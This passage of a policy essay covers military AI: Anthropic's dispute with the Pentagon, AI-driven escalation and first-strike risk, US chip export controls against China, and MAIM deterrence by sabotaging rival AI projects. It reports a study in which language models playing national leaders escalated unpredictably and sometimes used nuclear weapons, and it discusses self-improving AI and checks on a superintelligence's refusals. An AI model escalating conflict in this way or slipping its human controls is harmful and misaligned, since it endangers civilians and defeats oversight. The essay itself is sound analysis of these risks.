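Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. As reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the department decided first and found its reasons afterwards, since Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it. They also warned that no company could keep a safeguard the Pentagon disliked. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even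 after the talks had collapsed, which raises doubts about how urgent the danger was. Replacing the models takes time, however. In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The second designation stands for now.

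OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts ban mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department has accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like those it punished another supplier for setting, though the contracts may be less strict than OpenAI's summary suggests. Regan and Davidovic's first duty would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons until tests showed that they were safe and lawful. But a ban in a supplier's contract is weak, because the department can change suppliers.

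### Could military AI make a first strike more tempting?

No state is publicly known to have struck first because of AI. The evidence comes from accidents with older automated systems, from simulations, and from reasoning about what better systems might do.

**Shorter decision times.** A nuclear missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, which already leaves leaders little time to decide. Regan and Davidovic argue, without measurements, that weapons working at machine speed could make this worse, because a state that fears an attack too fast to answer might strike first. In a 2020 RAND wargame, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, but this was a single game whose players faced no real consequences. AI could also give leaders more time to think by sorting through warning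 data faster.

**Better tracking of hidden nuclear forces.** Submarines and mobile launchers deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all. AI that combined data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors might change that, but it would have to be extremely good. If a state had ten missile submarines at sea and its rival had the same independent chance of finding each one, that chance would have to be about 93% for the rival to have a 50% chance of finding all ten.

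| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Even with a 90 per cent chance of finding each submarine, the attacker would probably miss at least one, and a single submarine could destroy many cities. The chances may not be independent, though, since one breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet.

Attempts to track hidden weapons have had mixed results. The US Navy was often able to follow Soviet submarines during the Cold War, without modern AI. In 1991 coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks and had no confirmed kills. No government has publicly shown that AI lets it track all of a rival's nuclear forces. But a state that suspected, even wrongly, that its submarines were visible might put its forces on higher alert or fire first.

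Earlier automated military systems have made errors that looked like attacks. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alert a false alarm. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that their software had classified as missiles, killing three airmen. A similar mistake against a nuclear rival's aircraft could look deliberate.

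In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The result is a reason to test newer models before using them for advice. It isn't a forecast of what they would do, since the models in the study date from 2023 and no army had given them control of anything.

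The advice AI gives leaders may matter as much as what it controls. *Computer says war* deals with AI that informs decisions about whether to go to war, and raises the concern that people increasingly see the latest systems as human. Leaders who see a model as human may trust its judgement too readily, even if they make the formal decision themselves, as the American and Chinese governments say humans should.

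A calculation shows why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, and an officer like Petrov should doubt it. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 per cent, the same alarm is about 99 per cent likely to be real. But a brittle system may make more mistakes in a crisis, when aircraft and ships are moving in ways that were not in its training data. If it now gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, an alarm is only about 50 per cent likely to be real. An officer who relied on the peacetime error rate would be almost certain of an attack when the odds were even. Nobody can measure the system's error rate in a crisis in advance, because there have been too few nuclear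 crises to test it on.

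## Export controls as preventive denial

A government that fears a rival's military AI can try to keep the rival from getting the chips it would need. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, under two presidents and with several reversals. Officials have justified the controls in different ways, and the justification matters morally because keeping chips from an army is a much narrower aim than keeping a whole country behind.

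### The reasons officials gave

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible", an aim with no natural limit. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. BIS gave a narrower reason, saying that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, improve military decisions and abuse human rights.

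The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which computed as fast as its leading chip, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on "performance density". According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same power. BIS also extended the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It still described the chips as "critical for military advantage".

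By December 2024 the aims had broadened. BIS restricted the high-speed memory that AI chips need and added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* gives the military reason, which is that the chips could be used in advanced weapons. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

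In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule to manage the global spread of computing power. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. Many other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

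President Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, and in July it agreed to allow them again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, in return for a 25 per cent share. By November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he wanted to sell only "older chips", and said that if Americans did not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports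 that he suggested Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

Selling older chips makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, because Nvidia earns money and Chinese chipmakers lose customers. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the chips are a military danger, because a 25 per cent fee does not make them less useful to an army.

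### How the November 2026 rule works

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after Washington tightened its controls on China. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American authorities are investigating it over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

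BIS released its rule on remote access days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He returned to the job a week later. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said this controversy had driven the rule. If he is right, the timing had more to do with politics in Washington than with new evidence about China, though closing the remote access gap could still be a good idea. The administration was also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

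The main provision has been in force since 19 November. It requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States to have a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

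1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, and the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips, so the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 H100s. National Law Review gives these equivalents:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
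| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million H800 chip-hours. A cluster of 758 H100s would need five months to do the same work. The threshold would therefore have been enough for research and modest models, but not for training a 2026 frontier model in any reasonable time.

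BIS adds together the capacity that all covered customers rent from a data centre, so two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would pass the threshold. It also adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a single pool. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent small clusters from several unconnected operators, which would be useful for running finished models. If it connected them to train one large model, they would probably count as a single pool.

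Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre operator won't tell them, the law presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. "Commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users, are exempt as long as somebody reports the arrangement to BIS.

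The rule contains three other important changes:

- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is outside the controls.
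- The Diffusion Rule is formally gone, along with its country tiers and its licences for exporting the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It previously advised companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware or software. WilmerHale points out that BIS also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls always covered chips bought for data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that read the old rule differently to report themselves.

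### Does refusing to sell need a justification?

One view is that refusing to sell something is not an attack, and nobody has a right to buy an American chip. The criteria for using force therefore do not apply to export controls, and Washington needs no evidence about China's intentions. International law gives this view some support. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice declined to treat the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in other states' affairs, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans, with an exception for security. China filed a WTO complaint against the chip controls in December 2022.

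The shopkeeper argument works best when sellers choose for themselves. Export controls forbid a willing seller to trade, though this mainly concerns the US government and Nvidia. The new rule goes further, because it can stop a Malaysian company from renting its own chips to a Chinese customer. The United States can answer that it attached conditions to the original sale. That answer is weak for chips already in place, because their owners may have bought them while BIS was saying that renting out computing power needed no licence.

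Writers on the ethics of sanctions hold that economic measures can harm people. In a 1999 article, the philosopher Joy Gordon compared broad sanctions to a siege, in which civilians suffer first and rulers last. She had in mind the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which contributed to severe shortages of food and medicine. Cécile Fabre is more permissive in *Economic Statecraft* (2018). She argues that sanctions can be justified as a way to protect basic rights, even though they harm some innocent people.

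Chip controls are much closer to an arms embargo than to a siege, because they don't starve anyone. But Gordon's objection could become stronger. If AI matters as much to medicine and economic growth as its developers expect, keeping a country of 1.4 billion people permanently behind would seriously harm civilians. Officials who predict enormous benefits from AI can't also assume that losing access to it would do the Chinese public very little harm.

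*Jus ad vim*, the ethics of force short of war, lies between the two positions. Walzer called for such a theory in a 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinking of measures against Iraq such as no-fly zones and embargoes. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed it in a 2013 article, arguing that limited force needs less justification than war but that anyone using it must consider the probability of escalation. Refusing an export licence is not even limited force, so the theory applies only by analogy. The escalation test is still useful, because the worst harm from chip controls might come from China's response.

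The most reasonable conclusion is that the criteria apply, but require stronger evidence for measures that do more harm. Washington can refuse to sell a chip without being nearly certain of a Chinese attack, but it needs better reasons for pressing other countries to join in than for keeping its own chips at home. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

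### The criteria applied to chips

The controls have a just cause to the extent that they keep chips from armed forces that might use them in an unjust attack. Chinese military laboratories have sought Nvidia's chips, and Beijing has never ruled out using force against Taiwan. Keeping the largest possible lead is not a just cause on Walzer's or Luban's view, since both deny that a rival's growing strength is by itself a wrong that would justify war. A country can compete for a commercial lead without a just cause, but it should then defend the controls as competition, which would justify much less harm to others.

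Necessity is harder to show, because a milder measure might work. Refusing chips only to military buyers would be milder but hard to enforce, because American officials cannot see what happens inside a Chinese data centre, and a civilian company could pass its computing power to the army. A government looking for the least harmful effective measure might instead ban sales but allow supervised renting of chips in data centres outside China. The operator of such a data centre can check who its customers are and cut them off in a crisis, whereas Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold.

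American policy in 2026 came close to doing the opposite. In January BIS began reviewing sales of H200s to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, and in November it required a licence for data centres that rent 758 or more of these chips to Chinese companies. BIS will also review the new applications case by case, so it could still use the licences to set up supervised renting. But an operator can't always tell what a customer is computing, and a Chinese company might rent through an intermediary.

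Discrimination is a problem too, because most users of these chips are civilians. A defender of the controls can say that they target China's military capability and that commercial losses are a side effect. This defence fits the 2022 rule, as BIS described it, better than the December 2024 rules. If the aim is to delay Chinese AI in general, the losses of companies such as Alibaba are the means of achieving it. The exception for recommender systems is a narrow attempt to discriminate by use. A Chinese hospital group that wanted to train a large model to read scans would count towards the threshold just as a weapons laboratory would.

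Whether the harm is proportionate depends on how much the controls achieve.

### How much delay the controls buy

Epoch's estimate of a seven-month American lead is an average since 2023, and the gap has varied from about four months to fourteen. A steady gap could mean that the controls are failing, since China keeps up, or that they are working, since it would otherwise have caught up. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to praise American policy, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

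IFP's estimates, which ChinaTalk reported, allow a rough calculation of how much the controls delay Chinese developers. If having 16 times as much compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. Suppose that without the controls Chinese developers would still have had only a quarter as much compute as the Americans, because American companies spend more. They would then have been six and a half months behind, and the controls would account for the other six and a half months of the lead. If distillation recovers half of any lead, the controls add just over three months. The one-quarter figure is invented, but the calculation shows that the controls could work as intended and still cause only a short delay.

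Measuring the gap in months also leaves out quantity. A country with one-sixteenth of the compute might have a model nearly as good as the best American one but be able to run far fewer copies of it. That would limit how many AI agents it could use in a cyberattack and how many customers its companies could serve. Limiting the number of copies may be a better argument for the controls than delaying a rival's models by some months.

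Smuggling makes export controls less effective. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. On 8 December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

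Distillation is another way round the controls. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies and favours chip controls. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the three companies' models improved. Distillation lets a developer get by with fewer chips, but the developer still needs some to train the copy, and Anthropic cited this remaining need as a reason to keep the controls.

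China's own chips are improving from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Some of Huawei's supply came from abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei through intermediaries. The November rule's provisions on foreign factories are supposed to prevent such purchases.

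Supporters of chip sales argue, as Trump did, that denial encourages China to build its own industry. It probably does, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. But allowing sales may not reverse this. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips that Washington would have let them buy. Beijing seems to have decided that it cannot rely on a supplier whose government changes the rules every few months, and another reversal is unlikely to change that.

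On balance, the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though nobody knows well by how much. A delay of a few months would matter a lot if it came when AI was starting to build its own successors, or if governments used it to agree on safeguards. Otherwise, China will reach the same capability slightly later, with more of its own chip factories and less reason to cooperate.

### China's objections and counter-measures

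The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed and threatened counter-measures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

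The objection to long-arm jurisdiction is fair, since the rule governs business between Chinese companies and data centres in Malaysia or Brazil. But China claimed a similar power in October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply.

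China has generally retaliated by withholding materials. In December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after the Biden administration's last major tightening of chip controls on China. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites an American government estimate that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. China added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff dispute, and extended them that October.

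The Straits Times reports that those controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the trade war. After Trump and Xi agreed a truce, China suspended the October measures and the ban on the three minerals for a year. In November 2026, after another meeting between the two leaders, it extended the suspension of the minerals ban only until 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that exporters still need licences. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

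China never suspended its ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). That ban is easier to defend by the criterion of discrimination than the American rule, which also covers civilian companies. But the suspended minerals ban was as broad as any American control. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher quoted in the same article, defended his country's controls as a way to protect national security and prevent greater instability. American officials could say the same about theirs. Fear of what a rival will build justifies Beijing in withholding gallium as much as it justifies Washington in withholding chips.

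So far each side has answered economic measures with other economic measures. Brunstetter and Braun's escalation test asks whether that will last.

### The oil embargo of 1941

By July 1941 Japan had been at war in China for four years and was moving troops into southern Indochina. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. He seems to have expected that Japan could still buy some oil, but the officials who ran the freeze released no money for it, so the freeze became a complete embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut Japan off.

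Japan got about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. On 31 July Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil for two years, or 18 months if it went to war, and would do better to strike soon. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and to attack Pearl Harbor so that the American fleet could not stop them.

Roosevelt knew that an oil embargo could lead to war. Two days before the freeze, he told a group of civilian volunteers that if the United States had cut off Japan's oil a year earlier, Japan would probably have invaded the Dutch East Indies and there would have been war. The embargo put Japan in the position of the declining power in Fearon's model. Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States, but they expected their chances to get worse every month. Denial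 can therefore provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, because it makes the target weaker in the future but leaves it able to fight now.

The comparison with chips fails in several ways:

- **The cause.** Roosevelt was responding to a war of conquest already under way, so he had a stronger justification than a state that fears a future capability.
- **The urgency.** A navy without oil cannot leave port. China's existing chips will go on working for years, it makes more of its own, and most of its weapons do not need the most advanced ones.
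- **The substitute.** Japan could hope to capture oilfields and pump the oil. China could invade Taiwan, but TSMC's factories depend on foreign equipment, materials and engineers, and would be unlikely to work for a conqueror.
- **The cost of war.** Japan's leaders could imagine a limited war and a negotiated peace. A war between China and the United States could become nuclear.
- **Other ways to retaliate.** China can cut off minerals that American industry needs. Japan had nothing comparable.

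The chip controls are also worse than the embargo in that Washington has never told Beijing what would end them. It did tell Japan what it wanted, above all withdrawal from China and Indochina, although Japan's leaders found these terms unacceptable. If the purpose of the chip controls is to keep the largest possible lead, China could end them only by no longer trying to catch up. A government that wanted to reduce the risk could name conditions, such as limits on military AI that inspectors could check.

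The Chinese government has mostly responded to the controls by bargaining, restricting mineral exports in retaliation and building factories, and has not treated them as a reason for war. That could change if its leaders came to believe that AI would be as decisive as supporters of the strictest controls assume. Katzke and Futerman raise a similar objection to racing.

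## Deterrence by threatening a rival's AI project

A government that cannot hold a rival back by denying it chips may threaten to disable the rival's most advanced AI project. If the threat works, the government doesn't have to carry it out. The best-known such scheme is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power expects the others to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, argues that such threats already exist and that governments should make them more orderly.

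### What a deterrent threat needs

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the action look worse than holding back. A deterrent threat generally needs five things:

- **Capability.** The threatening state can do what it threatens.
- **Credibility.** The other side believes that it would, even if carrying out the threat is costly.
- **A clear line.** The other side knows what would trigger the response.
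- **Detection.** The threatening state would notice a crossing in time to respond.
- **Assurance.** The other side expects to be safe, or better off, if it holds back.

Assuring a rival that it will not be attacked if it stops its AI project is an easily overlooked part of deterrence. A state that expects an attack whether or not it continues has no reason to stop and may have a reason to speed up.

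In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. A nuclear power that threatens to destroy an attacker's cities is using punishment, while air defences deter by denial because they make a bombing raid likely to fail. Karl Mueller, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, points out that denial works only if a failed attempt leaves the attacker worse off, since a burglar who risks nothing will try every door, however good the locks are.

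MAIM relies mainly on denial. The sabotage would make the project fail, and its owner need not suffer any other harm.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. Their strategy combines deterrence with economic competition and measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

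Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default. A state close to building superintelligence could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project without waiting to find out which will happen. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, so the rivals have the means.

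The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement without any human researchers. A state that objected to a rival's project would climb an escalation ladder, starting with espionage and moving up through covert interference, open interference and physical attack on the project. The top rung is threats against things unrelated to AI. The rival could avoid further escalation at any point by stopping.

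The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. But the two arrangements work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What the response does** | Destroys the attacker's society | Disables the project |
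| **What has to stay vulnerable** | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He attributes the nuclear peace to the fact that neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid and that MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They add that MAIM needs to last only for some years, until governments can verify each other's conduct. The first point answers the charge that MAIM is a bad copy of MAD, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is no evidence that MAIM would work.

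The proposal includes several measures to make the threats less dangerous:

- Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance.
- Developers would build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one killed fewer people.
- Inspectors, perhaps using AI, would check that a project kept within agreed limits without learning its secrets.
- States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals took it for preparation to break out.

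### Whether the threat is believable

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can plainly carry out such a threat, because frontier AI depends on huge, expensive facilities that are hard to hide and on supply chains that a powerful state could interrupt. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr disagree in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In Mazarr's summary, they argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons.

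The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, because disabling one project is much easier than disabling a national industry but may not be enough. The United States has several frontier developers working close together, and if one lost a data centre, the others would carry on. China has much less compute, so a similar loss would probably hurt it more. The two countries are therefore unlikely to be equally able to carry out the threat, although the scheme is supposed to be mutual.

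Credibility is a bigger problem because the attacks most capable of stopping a project are the hardest to threaten believably. The threat of a small covert operation is believable because the attacker risks little, but the operation may only slow the project down. An attack large enough to end the project would be an open attack on a nuclear power. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear forces do much to discourage attacks on that scale. An attack below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, but he doubts that anyone, including the government under attack, knows where that threshold is.

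Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would take the risk once they understood what superintelligence could do to them. They expect attitudes to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Critics including Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that governments will have this much foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rival technology, and military cyber units prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. This is evidence that governments would use the lower rungs of the ladder, but a government may have plans to attack a data centre and still never give the order.

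Delaney reconstructs the argument in more detail in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The argument requires that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, that China is willing to sabotage the project, and that the United States backs down when threatened. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, China might be willing to sabotage the project, and the United States might still refuse to back down.

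Hendrycks and Khoja offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an analogy. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its case shows little about what the United States and China would dare do to each other. It also gives little support for deterrence, since years of threats did not persuade Iran to give up its programme and the strikes of June 2025 did not prevent a second war.

### Drawing the line and seeing it crossed

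A recursion is a better threshold for a threat than "AGI", which Hendrycks and Khoja agree is too vague for that purpose. But a developer may approach a recursion gradually. In one laboratory, AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people choose the questions, and in another, people might only approve the AI's plans. Neither laboratory has reached the threshold, because the definition requires full autonomy, but a nervous rival might think the second was close enough to justify carrying out the threat.

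Abecassis objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anybody could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Suppose spies need six weeks to learn that a recursion has begun, and their government needs two more to decide what to do. The government could still interrupt a recursion that takes a year, but one that takes a month would have finished about four weeks before the decision. If recursion proves too fast to interrupt, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin.

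They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Mueller partly supports this view, since a rival that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it.

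The analogy with cyberattacks fails on detection, because a country knows when its power grid has failed but may not know whether a rival's AI has begun to design its own successor. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws constrain people even when they use vague words such as "reasonable". But a court decides what was reasonable in a particular case, and no court would settle a disagreement between Washington and Beijing about whether a training run was a bid for dominance.

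Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what it is running. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney argues that a rival's capabilities will become even harder to judge as developers keep their best models in-house for longer. Spies could provide the missing information, and in his IAPS analysis he expects China to follow American projects closely because American security probably cannot keep it out. But he adds that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese intelligence might see exactly what an American laboratory was doing and not regard it as a threat.

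Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, argues that poor visibility and sudden advances in capability would be destabilising. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which would frighten governments with or without MAIM. They are right about the fear, but MAIM changes how a government might act on it. A government that overestimated its rival might otherwise waste money on a crash programme, but under a doctrine of sabotage it might attack a project that was no threat.

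Their claims about attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, are also in tension. They argue that MAIM does not need it, because the risk of sabotage deters a developer whoever the saboteur might be. But they also want to use the early rungs of the ladder to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage cannot do that reliably. The developer might blame faulty equipment or the wrong country, and would not know whom to negotiate with or what would satisfy them.

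### What a state gains by holding back

Rehman and colleagues raise an objection that applies to deterrence by denial in general. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try to continue.

The objection depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed and on what else the state stands to lose. Suppose that the project is worth V to the state if it succeeds, that the state loses C if rivals sabotage it, and that holding back is worth H. If rivals have a chance s of disabling the project, racing is worth (1 − s)V − sC on average. The state does better to hold back when

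s > (V − H)/(V + C).

With V set at 100, this gives the following thresholds:

| Loss from sabotage (C) | Value of holding back (H) | Sabotage must be at least this likely to succeed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 10 | 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% |

Rehman and colleagues describe something like the top row. Few threats are 91 per cent certain to succeed. If the rival had an 80 per cent chance each of noticing the project, deciding to act, and then succeeding, the overall chance of success would be only 51 per cent. That is barely enough in the third row and comfortably enough in the fourth. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a threat of denial works much better with some punishment added, or with some reward for restraint.

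Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied specifically to recursion would push that state towards less risky methods. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it protected its project heavily and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile.

The first of these points is the best. A state that gave up recursion could still develop and sell AI, so it would lose much less than its whole programme, which makes H larger. The last point is doubtful, because a government that expects sabotage has a defensive reason to protect its data centres, and it also needs to protect them from criminals. Treating that protection as proof of aggression would create a security dilemma in which no government could safely guard its own computers.

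The commitment problem also makes assurance hard to provide, since no state can be sure how its rival would use a finished superintelligence. Delaney suggests that AI might eventually help in two ways. Better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, or developers could build a superintelligence that refused to help its own government overpower other countries. Both ideas are speculative, and for the second, a rival would need some way to check that the refusal had not been switched off.

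Every state capable of sabotage has to promise not to use it, and these states have different interests. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An agreement between the United States and China to leave each other's approved projects alone might make Russia feel less safe.

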